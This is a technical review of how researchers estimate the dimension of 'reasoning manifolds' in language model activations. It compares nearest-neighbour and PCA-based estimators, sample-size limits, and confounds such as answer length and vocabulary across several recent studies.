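# Can a manifold of reasoning be estimated reliably across language models and tasks?

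## What a reasoning manifold is and what a reliable estimate would be

A reasoning manifold is a low-dimensional surface in a language model's activation space, the space of vectors the model computes internally. Several research groups report that a model's activations stay close to such a surface while the model works through a problem. Their estimates of its dimension range from under ten to about five hundred, in spaces with thousands of dimensions. The groups do not all define the term the same way, and they measure it with different tools, so their estimates should be compared with care.

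### Layers, activations and chains of thought

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compares two Llama models from Meta. The smaller has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the larger has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192. The vector that a model holds for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state, and the number of entries in it is the ambient dimension.

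Each layer adds something to the vector and passes the sum on. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, write the update as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the activation after layer l, a(l) is the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) is the output of a small network that processes each token separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Because attention draws only on the current token and earlier ones, the last token's activation is the only one that can reflect the whole text so far, and many studies collect just that one.

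A chain of thought is text in which a model works through intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Users can prompt a model to write one, and developers train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 to do so using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model produces one token at a time, and each token adds one activation vector at every layer. A 500-token solution therefore gives 500 vectors per layer, and a thousand such solutions give half a million. The vectors a researcher keeps form the point cloud, which is used to estimate the manifold's dimension.

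### The manifold hypothesis

A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, but almost every point in that space looks like static. The manifold hypothesis holds that data such as images and text lie on or near a surface of far fewer dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, note that the hypothesis is still disputed, although many researchers think it partly explains the success of deep learning. The surface's dimension, called the intrinsic dimension, is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point on it.

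Of the several ways to make this exact, the pointwise dimension matters most here. It measures how the share of the data inside a ball around a data point grows with the ball's radius r. If the data lie along a line, doubling r doubles the share. On a sheet, doubling r quadruples it, and on a d-dimensional surface, doubling r multiplies it by 2^d. The pointwise dimension is the exponent d in the limit as r shrinks to zero.

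Applying the hypothesis to activations instead of data requires a further assumption. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) assumes that, at each layer, all the hidden states a model can produce lie on one smooth, connected surface whose dimension is far below the ambient dimension. This is a strong claim, and Mabrok cites statistical tests by Robinson and colleagues in which raw token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, did not behave like a manifold. For later layers, Mabrok estimates an intrinsic dimension of 1 to 3% of the ambient dimension in six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. These estimates are for hidden states in general, with no chain of thought involved, so a low dimension alone does not indicate reasoning.

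### Intrinsic and linear dimension

A surface can have few dimensions and still bend through many. Take a number t between 0 and 2π and send it to the point

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos mt, sin mt)

As t runs through its range, the point traces a closed curve in a space of 2m dimensions. The single coordinate t locates any point on the curve, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. Yet no flat subspace with fewer than 2m dimensions contains the curve. If t is uniformly distributed over its range, each of the 2m coordinates has variance 1/2 and no two are correlated. Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the straight directions along which data vary most, then finds 2m directions of equal variance, so there is no reason to drop any of them. With m = 50, the linear dimension is 100, or 95 if the threshold is 95% of the variance.

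When the surface is flat, its intrinsic and linear dimensions are equal. When it curves, the linear dimension is larger if it counts every direction in which the data vary. If it counts only enough directions to reach a variance threshold, it can be smaller than the intrinsic dimension. For example, a flat ten-dimensional cloud with 96% of its variance along one axis needs only one principal component to reach a 95% threshold.

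The same curve shows how much an estimate of intrinsic dimension depends on sampling. If 20 points are spaced evenly along it, again with m = 50, every pair lies about 10 units apart, so no method based on distances could detect that the points lie on a curve. With 10,000 points, each has close neighbours on either side, and such methods can detect the single dimension.

### Three objects under one name

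*REMA* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's "Reasoning Manifold" as the structure that its activations form across all its correct answers to a task. The true manifold is unknown, so Li and colleagues approximate it from a sample of correct answers. At each layer, they average the activations over every token of an answer to get one vector per question, and keep the vectors from questions the model got right. This can leave few vectors. One of their models solves 11.6% of a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, which leaves 58 vectors at each layer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the approximation depends on how dense and varied the correct samples are.

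Huang and colleagues instead use "manifold" to mean a flat subspace. They study overthinking, in which reasoning models keep rechecking finished work, and they want a subspace to steer in. They take one final-token activation per maths problem, run PCA, and treat the span of the leading components as the manifold. The top ten components account for over 70% of the variance. This manifold is linear by construction, and its dimension depends on the variance threshold, since a stricter cutoff than 70% would retain more components from the same data.

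Anderson studies a set of reasoning trajectories. Each trajectory is the sequence h₀, h₁, …, h_T of final-layer activations, where h₀ belongs to the last token of the prompt and each later vector to one token of the model's answer. Although the work's title and framing concern these trajectories, its headline dimensions come only from the starting points h₀, one per problem, which the model computes before generating any reasoning. Anderson separately counts linear dimensions along each trajectory. In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimate an intrinsic dimension for each prompt's own trajectory and then aggregate over prompts, and the result is often below ten.

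These dimensions need not match. Suppose that questions differ along b directions, and that activations move along w other directions while the model writes an answer. Averaging over a long answer cancels most of the movement, so a cloud of averages has dimension b. A single answer's path spans at most w dimensions, and pooling every token of every answer gives b + w. All three results would be correct. For Anderson's science questions on the smaller Llama model, the starting points need 237 principal components to explain 95% of their variance. Individual paths need about 51, based on the ratio of 4.65 that Anderson reports between the two counts. The intrinsic dimension of the starting points is between 15 and 25.

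It is also odd to assign a dimension to a single path. A smooth curve has dimension 1, so an estimate of six or eight for one answer must come from the way activations jump between tokens. These jumps are large. Anderson finds that consecutive steps along a trajectory have an average cosine similarity of about −0.4, so each step partly undoes the one before. Independent random draws from a fixed high-dimensional cloud would give about −0.5. By this measure, a trajectory resembles a scatter of points around a centre more than a path.

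### Four tests of reliability

The first requirement for a reliable estimate is that it stays the same, within a stated margin, when it is recomputed on new problems or on new answers to the same problems. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) give a good example of how to check this in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*. They draw four independent samples for every condition, and the spread between samples is usually too small to see on their plots.

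Agreement means that different estimators return similar numbers for the same point cloud. TwoNN, which uses each point's two nearest neighbours, is a special case of the Levina-Bickel maximum likelihood estimator, which uses k of them, and Schulte and Rügamer show that both aim at the pointwise dimension. According to the appendix to *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025), both also assume that points scatter around any given point at a locally constant density. If the density varies, both go wrong together, so their agreement is weak evidence that either estimate is accurate.

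Disagreement between estimators is also ambiguous, because they may measure different things. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) reports that four common estimators, including TwoNN and maximum likelihood, capture "complementary but non-equivalent aspects" of intrinsic dimension. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, notes more generally that intrinsic dimension, the rank of the covariance matrix and the number of factors in the data are different quantities and need not agree. A large gap between PCA and TwoNN estimates may simply mean that the manifold is curved. Agreement is therefore a fair test only between estimators of the same quantity.

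A result is general if it holds across model families and tasks. Models in one family share a developer, an architecture and usually training data, so results from two sizes of Llama are not fully independent. Anderson lists using only Llama models as a limitation.

The remaining question is whether the estimate is valid, meaning that it measures what it is said to measure. For a reasoning manifold, this involves two claims, that the number is the dimension of a surface and that the surface has something to do with reasoning. Testing the second claim requires a comparison with activations from text that involves no reasoning, or from reasoning that failed. Li and colleagues also estimated the dimension for incorrect answers and found that it was low for those too. Ma and colleagues found that models with lower-dimensional trajectories do not reliably reason better, and they report controls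 in which a compact manifold did not appear. One control replaces the questions with weakly structured prompts, which is the right kind of comparison. Another shuffles the order of the tokens within a trajectory before recomputing the dimension. If this means reordering the stored vectors, as the description suggests, it cannot change the estimate, because the estimator depends only on which points are in the set, not on their order.

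### Why a stable number can still mislead

Repetition, agreement and generality all test for consistency, and an error that every measurement shares is consistent too.

Karasan shows that parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many principal components to keep, gives almost perfectly repeatable results that depend in part on an arbitrary choice of axes. The method shuffles each coordinate of the data independently, which destroys the correlations between coordinates, and keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data produce. Karasan rotated the activation spaces of five models and adjusted the adjacent weights so that each model computed the same outputs as before. A count that describes the model should not change under this rotation. In a control where the variances along the principal components stayed exactly the same, the count still changed for 1,141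 of 1,200 texts. Rerunning the analysis with a new random seed changed none of the 1,200 decisions that depended on it. Rotations preserve distances and principal-component variances, so nearest-neighbour estimates and PCA counts at a fixed share of variance do not have this fault.

The choice of words in a sample can affect its estimated dimension. Osman and colleagues compared nouns with prepositions by cutting Wikipedia passages off at a target word and collecting that word's activation at every layer of the model Qwen3-8B. They then estimated the dimension of 10,000 such vectors for each word class. The estimates were much higher for nouns than for prepositions at nearly every layer. The order reversed when they matched the vocabularies, using 25 distinct words per class and 400 occurrences of each, so the original difference can't simply be attributed to nouns having richer meanings.

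This happens because the estimate depends on whether a point's neighbours are the same word or other words. The experiment used GRIDE, an estimator related to TwoNN, to compare each point's distance to its 64th nearest neighbour with its distance to its 128th. Activations of the same word in different contexts cluster together. If a word occurs more than 128 times in the sample, all these neighbours can be the same word, and the estimate describes how one word varies with context. If it occurs only a few times, the neighbours are other words, and the estimate describes the spread of the vocabulary. For N samples and k neighbours, with every word equally frequent, the shift from the first case to the second begins at N/k distinct words, here 10,000/128, or about 78. The original sample had about 43 distinct prepositions and more than 2,600 distinct nouns, so the comparison was between two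 different quantities.

None of the consistency tests would have detected this, because the values barely changed between samples and the dependence on vocabulary recurred in all eight models and with other estimators. Comparing legal with mathematical reasoning carries the same risk, since the answers differ in vocabulary as well as in reasoning.

Schulte and Rügamer question whether the usual estimators track intrinsic dimension at all. The pointwise dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next if the layer is Lipschitz, meaning that it never stretches distances by more than some fixed factor L. The ball of radius r around an output contains the images of all inputs within r/L of the original point, so the share of data in output balls shrinks no faster than the share in input balls as r goes to zero. The dimension is the exponent of this shrinkage, so it cannot grow. Yet many studies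 find that the estimates rise over a network's early layers and fall over the later ones, which researchers have read as a sign that the network is forming abstractions. An estimate that rises has a bias that changes from layer to layer, so even the shape of the layer profile is suspect. Schulte and Rügamer find this rise in three language models from different families, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, so agreement across models does not show that the estimates are accurate.

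The argument applies less well to language models than to image classifiers. Researchers usually collect the last token's activation, and attention adds information from all the earlier tokens to it at every layer. The theorem limits the dimension of the whole sequence of activations, but the last activation alone could gain dimensions as it takes in context. I don't think this resolves the problem, though.

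A model with a finite vocabulary and a limit on input length can produce only finitely many activations at any layer, and a finite set has a pointwise dimension of exactly zero. Strictly, then, the true layer profile is flat, with dimension zero at every layer. A nearest-neighbour method measures the rate at which the data fill space over the distances between sampled points, and those distances depend on how many points the researcher collected and from which texts. An estimate of 20 dimensions from 500 problems could therefore change with 50,000 problems, even if the model stayed the same.

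## Which activations are measured

A dimension estimate uses only some of the activations that a model computes. Researchers choose a layer, token positions, a source of text and a sample size before they run an estimator. Each of these choices can change the estimate, and some differ between the groups of answers that a study compares.

### Layer and position

Researchers can record more than one vector at a single layer. They can record the running sum in the residual stream, h(l), or only m(l), the term that the per-token network adds to it. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* records both in 28 open-weight models, at the last token of multiple-choice questions. The dimension of m(l) typically rises to a peak in the middle layers and then falls, while the dimension of h(l) changes more smoothly. Two studies of the same model and questions could therefore report different layer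 profiles if one measured h(l) and the other m(l).

The choice of layer can also change the direction of an effect. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* finds that putting more solved examples before the question in a prompt lowers the dimension at the last layer. Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, average the estimate over all layers, and find that it rises until there are about five or ten examples, then levels off or falls. The two results need not conflict, because a rise in the middle layers would not show at the last one.

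Both studies take the vector at the last token of the prompt. If every prompt ends in the same word, such as "Answer:", the vectors differ only because of information that attention has brought in from earlier tokens. Vectors from generated text also vary with the token the model has just written, and Osman and colleagues' results for nouns and prepositions showed how much vocabulary alone can affect the vectors. The drawback of the last prompt token is that it comes before any reasoning, as Anderson's starting points do.

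A single vector may also be too little to describe what a model is doing at a given moment. *Chaos in reason* (2026), which treats text generation as a dynamical system, finds that distances between single hidden states are often noisy and poorly correlated with differences in meaning, and argues that a window of past states describes the model better. This could affect nearest-neighbour estimates, which normally use distances between single vectors. However, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, studied a related kind of vector, the list of log-probabilities that a model assigns to every possible next token, and found that joining several consecutive vectors into one made a negligible difference to their dimension.

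### One vector per answer or one per token

Averaging the activations over an answer, as Li and colleagues do, reduces but does not remove the movement from token to token. If the movements were independent, the remainder after T tokens would be proportional to 1/√T, so it would be five times as large for a 20-token answer as for a 500-token answer. Nearest-neighbour estimators rely on the smallest distances between points, so this remainder can raise the estimated dimension.

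Ma and colleagues build each cloud from the tokens of one answer, which can contain up to 15,000 tokens. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) applies TwoNN to a smaller unit, the vectors of a single "latent thought". A latent thought is a reasoning step that a model carries out in vectors instead of words. The paper discards the most extreme tenth of the distance ratios to limit the effect of outliers. Neither kind of cloud contains variation between questions.

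Pooling tokens from many answers brings that variation back. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues start with one type of question from a general-knowledge benchmark and add twelve more types one at a time, and the estimated dimension grows. This experiment presumably pools tokens across answers, because an average of separate per-answer estimates has no obvious reason to grow steadily as questions are added. If so, we would expect the dimension to grow whatever the model does while it reasons, because the added questions introduce new directions along which the questions differ.

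A researcher also chooses whose text to use. Du and Tanaka-Ishii feed every model the same 60 long articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so differences in wording between models cannot affect the result. Well-trained models converge on a dimension of about 6.5 for these articles. Program code gives about 5, and text with shuffled words usually gives more than 10. When models write their own answers, differences in their text also affect the result. A model that keeps repeating itself would probably score low, since repetitive text has a low dimension.

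### Fifty questions, thirty tokens each

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, looked for the layers where a model turns particular words into abstract rules. They had the model generate at most 30 tokens for each of 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using greedy decoding (always picking the most probable next token). At every step they stored the activation at the last position in each layer, which gives at most 50 × 30 = 1,500 vectors per layer. They estimated the dimension from these vectors using nearest-neighbour maximum likelihood with k = 20.

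Zhang and colleagues find that the estimated dimension dips in the middle layers of their main model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and take this as a sign that the model compresses its input into rules there. They report the same qualitative pattern in two other Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and a Gemma 3 model, although Gemma has a broad low region instead of a clear minimum. Schulte and Rügamer's estimates for Llama-3.1-8B rise over the early layers, and many other studies find a peak where Zhang and colleagues find a dip. These studies differ in the text, tokens and number of points they use, so it is hard to say which choice explains the different results.

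Zhang and colleagues support their reading with a second experiment. They wrote word sequences that follow patterns such as ABBA in two vocabularies with no words in common, so that "cat dog dog cat" matches "oil pig pig oil". They then trained a classifier on one vocabulary to recognise the pattern from what each layer adds to the activation, and tested it on the other. It did best in the middle layers, which is good evidence that those layers carry information about rules. But the experiment doesn't show that the dip in dimension has anything to do with those rules, because the dimension was estimated from maths answers, and the two results are connected only by occurring at a similar depth.

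The 30-token limit also means that the dimension estimates cover only the first sentence or two of each answer. They may miss most of the working, since Zhang and colleagues let answers run to 2,048 tokens when they analyzed attention heads.

### Neighbours from the same answer

Only the 50 questions are independent draws, so the 1,500 vectors are not independent observations. The tokens of one answer all follow the same question, and the model computes the activation for token 21 from nearly the same text as the one for token 20. A margin of error should therefore come from resampling whole questions, as Ma and colleagues do with their prompts, rather than individual tokens.

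The dependence can also shift the estimate itself. The estimator uses each token's 20 nearest neighbours, and up to 29 other tokens come from the same answer, so all 20 neighbours can come from that answer. If they do, the estimate describes how activations move within an answer and misses the directions along which questions differ. The estimate therefore depends on how many neighbours share an answer, which may change with depth. Zhang and colleagues found that the identity of the current word is harder to recover from what the middle layers add. Neighbours in the outer layers might then often be the same word in different answers, while neighbours in the middle layers are different words in the same answer. This change could produce a dip in the estimate without any compression into rules. Counting the neighbours that share an answer at each layer would test this and would take very little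 computation.

Researchers who study dynamical systems know the problem from time series. *Evidence for chaotic behaviour in pulsar spin-down rates* (2012) describes a system whose state moves over a surface of several dimensions. The path it follows has only one dimension. If an instrument records the path often enough, the nearest neighbours of each point are the points recorded just before and after it, and a distance-based method measures the dimension of the path instead of the surface. The estimate is often too low, as *Revisiting Evidence of Chaos in X-ray Light Curves* (2016) notes.

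The standard remedy belongs to a quantity called the correlation dimension. Let C(r) be the share of all pairs of points that lie closer together than r. On a D-dimensional surface, C(r) grows like r^D when r is small, so D is the slope of log C(r) against log r. In 1986 Theiler proposed leaving out pairs that are close in time:

C(r) = the share of pairs (i, j) with |i − j| > w whose distance is below r

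Here i and j are positions in the recording, and w is the Theiler window. Datseris, Kottlarz and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating fractal dimensions*, find the delay at which each coordinate's information about its own later values first reaches a minimum, and set w to the largest of these delays. *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods* recommends a wide window, because the usual measures of how long correlations last detect only linear ones. A window that is too wide leaves too few pairs to count.

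The correction can also make the estimate worse. *Finite-size occupancy scaling of apparent fractal dimensions in stochastic trajectories* (2026) tests it on a random walk in four-dimensional space, whose path has a true dimension of 2. A random subsample of the points gives 2.00, while a Theiler window of 100 steps gives 3.09 because it removes consecutive points, which are part of the path's fine structure.

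It isn't obvious which of these cases a chain of thought resembles. Anderson's negative cosine similarities show that its activations jump from token to token, so they do not form a smooth, densely recorded path. For pooled answers, the more natural correction is to exclude all neighbours from the same answer, which would still leave each point in the GSM8K sample with up to 1,470 candidates. Reporting the estimate with and without the exclusion would show how much the exclusion changes it.

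The published procedures of several studies include no such step. Zhang and colleagues search for neighbours among all the other samples at a layer, Ma and colleagues describe no exclusion for the tokens of a single answer, and Du and Tanaka-Ishii count every pair. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) tests a different assumption, that the density around a token is constant, and finds that it roughly holds out to about 20 neighbours among the 1,024 tokens of a single prompt. That supports using a k of around 20 but does not show that the tokens are independent.

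Studies that take one vector per prompt avoid the problem within answers, but their prompts can still overlap. Janapati and Ji built 5,000 prompts from a pool of 1,000 solved examples, so with 20 examples per prompt, each example appeared about 100 times. They suspected that this overlap made the vectors artificially similar and caused the dimension to level off. When they repeated the experiment without reusing examples, the trend was the same.

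### How many points a dimension needs

A sample of N points contains about N²/2 pairs. If the points fill a D-dimensional region, the share of pairs closer than a fraction ρ of the region's size is about ρ^D. To measure a slope down to that distance, a researcher needs at least one pair that close, so N²ρ^D/2 must be at least 1. Ignoring the factor of 2, this gives the Eckmann-Ruelle limit, which *Fractal Properties and Characterizations* (2020) states in the form

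D ≤ 2 log N / log(1/ρ)

If the distances span a factor of ten (ρ = 1/10), the right-hand side is 2 log₁₀ N, which is 6 for 1,000 points, about 6.4 for 1,500 and 8 for 10,000. An estimate near this limit may reflect the sample size rather than the data, according to *Qualitative dynamics of wavepackets in turbulent jets* (2016).

Other rules require far more points. *The prediction of future from the past* (2012) reports that Smith proposed about 42^D points for dimension D, so 1,500 points would be too few for even two dimensions. According to the same article, many researchers in the 1980s ignored such limits and published misleading results in important journals. Datseris and colleagues mention one line of work that claimed the whole climate system has a dimension of about 3.

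None of these limits applies exactly to TwoNN or nearest-neighbour maximum likelihood. Estimating the correlation dimension requires fitting a slope over a range of distances. Nearest-neighbour estimators compare distances around each point and combine thousands of these comparisons, so they can work with a very narrow range. In 20 dimensions, the 20th neighbour is typically only about 1.16 times as far away as the first. Nearest-neighbour estimators therefore have no ceiling at 2 log₁₀ N. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* reports dimensions of up to 37, for which the correlation limit would require about 3 × 10¹⁸ points.

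They instead need the neighbours to be close enough that the surface between them looks flat and evenly filled. If N points fill a D-dimensional ball evenly, the distance from the central point to its k-th nearest neighbour is about (k/N)^(1/D) of the ball's radius. The last column of the table applies this formula to a sample the size of Zhang and colleagues'.

| Dimension | Points needed, Eckmann-Ruelle (tenfold range) | Points needed, Smith | Distance to 20th neighbour among 1,500 points, as a share of the radius |
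|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,764 | 12% |
| 6 | 1,000 | 5.5 billion | 49% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 65% |
| 20 | 10 billion | 2.9 × 10³² | 81% |

In 20 dimensions, then, the "local" neighbourhood reaches most of the way to the edge of the cloud, so the estimate depends on the cloud's edges and overall shape as well as its dimension. A low estimate also doesn't guarantee that the dimension is low. Datseris and colleagues tested an estimator that, like TwoNN, obtains the dimension by fitting a Pareto distribution, and it returned apparently significant low dimensions for stock-market data. They conclude that the estimator itself cannot justify a claim of low dimension.

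The most direct check is to repeat the estimate on larger and smaller samples. *Less is More* (2025) does this for word vectors from the last layer of RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words. The estimates level off as the number of text sequences grows. Janapati and Ji chose 5,000 prompts to keep TwoNN stable. When answers are pooled, the check should vary the number of questions. Raising the limit from 30 to 300 tokens per answer would give the GSM8K sample up to 15,000 vectors per layer, but they would still come from 50 questions.

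### Length, final token and format

A comparison between two groups of answers, such as correct and incorrect ones, is less reliable the more the groups differ in other ways. They are most likely to differ in length, which affects every way of collecting vectors. Averages over short answers keep more token-to-token movement. In a pooled cloud, tokens from longer answers have more neighbours from the same answer, so the estimate reflects more of the movement within answers. Final tokens differ in how much text precedes them. Du and Tanaka-Ishii varied how many earlier tokens a model could see while it read the same articles. The dimension rose from about 3 at the shortest contexts to about 8 at 32 tokens, then fell to about 6.5.

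However, *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reports that intrinsic dimension, estimated with TwoNN, maximum likelihood and two other methods, stays constant as the input gets longer and as the reasoning proceeds. Length therefore need not distort every estimate, but a study that compares groups of unequal length still has to show that length did not distort its own estimates.

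Ma and colleagues argue that differences in generation settings did not confound their comparison of models, because every model had the same temperature, which controls randomness, and the same 15,000-token limit. But equal settings do not ensure answers of equal length. Ma and colleagues also recomputed their measures on truncated answers to check that unusually long ones were not responsible for the low dimensions. They report that this control, like their others, did not reproduce the compact manifolds. Taken literally, this means the low dimension disappeared when the answers were cut short, which would make length part of the explanation.

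Zhang and colleagues control for length in their classifier test, where every pattern has four words, but not when they measure how similarly each layer arranges the patterns in the two vocabularies. That measurement mixes three-word patterns such as ABA with four-word patterns such as ABBA. A layer whose activations depended only on the number of words would arrange the two vocabularies in partly the same way and would appear to share a rule across them.

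The final token can mislead in a similar way. Suppose correct answers end in a full stop, while many incorrect ones hit the token limit and break off mid-sentence. The final-token vectors of the correct answers would then all come from the same token, while those of the incorrect answers would come from many different tokens. This mismatch in vocabulary is like the one between Osman and colleagues' prepositions and nouns. The two estimates would differ even if the reasoning were equally good.

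Format varies most between tasks. Anderson separates reasoning from answers with task-specific markers such as "Final:", "Answer:" or "Verdict:", and omits trajectories with fewer than ten activations from one of the measurements. Both steps are sensible, but a minimum length removes more answers from tasks with short solutions than from tasks with long ones. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* uses multiple-choice questions partly to reduce the influence of length and fluency, and shuffles the options so that a model's preference for one letter cannot determine the result.

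Studies of open-ended answers have less control over format, but they can cut all answers to the same length, take equal numbers from each group and record the vector at a marker that every answer contains. They can also compare the longer half of the correct answers with the shorter half. If the two halves differ as much as correct and incorrect answers do, length alone could explain the result.

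## Counting linear dimensions with principal components

The simplest way to estimate the dimension of a point cloud is to count the straight directions in which it varies. Principal component analysis finds these directions and the variance along each one, but researchers still need a rule for how many to count. In the example below, common rules give answers from about 4 to 61 for the same data.

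### From a point cloud to a spectrum

PCA starts from a table X with one row for each of N activations and one column for each of D coordinates. The first step, centring, subtracts each column's mean, which moves the middle of the cloud to the origin. The second step computes the covariance matrix,

C = XᵀX / (N − 1)

The diagonal of C holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. The third step finds the directions v that C stretches or shrinks without turning:

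Cv = λv

These directions (eigenvectors) are the principal components, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along v. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, form the spectrum, and their sum is the total variance.

For example, if two coordinates each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4, the points scatter along the diagonal line where the coordinates are equal. The eigenvalues are 9 along this line and 1 across it, so one component accounts for 90% of the variance even though the original coordinates contribute equally.

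Leaving out the centring can change the result completely. If the mean of the cloud has a squared length of 900 and the total variance is 100, at least 90% of the mean squared distance from the origin lies along one direction, whatever the cloud's shape.

Software usually works from the singular values of X without forming C. Each singular value σ corresponds to an eigenvalue λ = σ²/(N − 1) of C. Some of the measures below use σ and others use σ², and the choice makes a large difference to the result.

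### From a spectrum to one number

An example spectrum has one eigenvalue of 50, ten of 2 and sixty of 0.5. They add up to 100, so each eigenvalue is also the percentage of the variance that its component explains.

The most common rule is to keep just enough leading components to reach a chosen share of the variance. The first 11 reach 70%, but each further percentage point takes two more of the small components, so reaching 90% takes 51 and reaching 95% takes 61. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, describes cutoffs such as 80% or 90% as simple and often arbitrary rules of thumb. Anderson counts components at 95%, while Huang and colleagues' ten components hold just over 70%, so the two counts would not be comparable even if they came from the same cloud.

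The participation ratio needs no cutoff:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out that one extra tiny eigenvalue barely changes the ratio but raises the matrix's rank by one. In the example, the ratio is 10,000/2,555, or about 3.9. Squaring gives the largest eigenvalue most of the weight. When the top component holds a share p of the variance, the ratio can't exceed 1/p², so here it would stay below 4 whatever the other seventy eigenvalues were. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work in which the number of leading components given by the ratio typically explained 70 to 80% of the variance. In this example, the top four explain only 56%.

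Effective rank replaces the squares with entropy. If pᵢ is the share of the total that belongs to component i, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

With shares of variance, the example gives about 15. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio never exceeds this value, and equals it when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

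However, "effective rank" refers to several quantities. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, define it for any matrix, with shares proportional to the singular values, not their squares. This gives 15 for the covariance matrix C but about 60 for the data table X, because taking square roots gives small components more weight. For language models, *Combining Entropy and Matrix Nuclear Norm for Enhanced Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) computes the entropy from the covariance matrix, while *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) computes effective rank from the table of activations. *SPARE* (2026), which compresses the memory of models that carry a running state from token to token, uses "effective rank" for a count at a variance threshold.

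The table compares these measures on the example and on two altered versions. One version lacks the top component. The other splits the sixty smallest components into 120 of half the size.

| Measure | Example | Without the top component | With 120 smaller components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% threshold | 11 | 40 | 11 |
| 90% threshold | 51 | 60 | 91 |
| 95% threshold | 61 | 65 | 111 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 45 | 3.9 |
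| Effective rank from C | 15 | 57 | 19 |
| Effective rank from X | 60 | 67 | 108 |

The participation ratio depends almost entirely on the top component, while the 95% count depends mostly on the small ones. If only one of them changes, that measure indicates which part of the spectrum has changed.

None of these numbers describes a shape. In Del Giudice's example, an ellipsoid with an effective dimension of 2.5 looks more like a flat disc than one with an effective dimension of exactly 2. Noise also raises effective dimension by weakening the correlations between coordinates.

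A high value can also be read as a good sign. *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the effective rank of a reasoning trajectory to measure how widely a model explores. It assumes that simple linear functions of the activations can recover meaning. A trajectory of T tokens cannot have a rank above T, so a longer answer can reach a higher score even if its ideas are no more varied.

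### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis tries to separate real structure from noise by comparing the spectrum with that of data that have no correlations. Horn proposed it in 1965, using simulated data with the same variances as the original. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, describe the popular later version, which shuffles the data instead:

1. Centre the data and compute the singular values.
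2. Shuffle each column independently, which removes the correlations.
3. Repeat the shuffle, for example 19 times, and record the singular values each time.
4. Keep the first component if its singular value exceeds a chosen percentile of the largest values from the shuffled data. Then test the second component against the second-largest values, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

The method did well in early simulations where the right answer was known, and most of its errors were overestimates. Decades later, *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) gave a theory of why it works, proving that in certain high-dimensional models the method reliably selects the large components but not the smaller ones.

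Smaller components can fail the test because of what Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. Shuffling keeps each coordinate's variance, including the part that comes from a dominant component. In the shuffled data this variance looks like noise, which raises the threshold for every later component. To correct for this, Dobriban and Owen subtract each accepted component before testing the next. But this can make the method accept too many components, and they judged that it did so on a set of human genetic data unless they also raised the threshold. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still describes existing versions of the method as sensitive to large signals.

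### Few samples

After centring, N vectors span at most N − 1 dimensions. One of Li and colleagues' models gave 58 correct answers, so the analysis could find at most 57 linear dimensions.

A small sample also distorts the spectrum below that limit. Suppose a cloud has variance 1 in each of 4,096 directions and a researcher samples 1,024 vectors from it. According to the random matrix theory that Dobriban and Owen use, the nonzero sample eigenvalues spread between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)², where γ is the number of coordinates divided by the number of samples. Here γ = 4, so a quarter of the eigenvalues range from about 1 to 9 and the rest are zero. The cloud then appears to have some strong directions and many empty ones, even though its variance is the same in every direction.

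Chun and colleagues derive a simple approximation for the effect on the participation ratio. When a researcher records every coordinate, as is normal for language models, it reduces to

1/PR(sample) ≈ 1/N + 1/PR(true)

The approximation assumes that the vectors have similar lengths and that the true ratio is fairly large. Under it, if the true ratio were 100 for both groups, the estimates would still differ because of group size, at about 37 for the 58 correct answers and about 82 for the same model's 442 incorrect ones.

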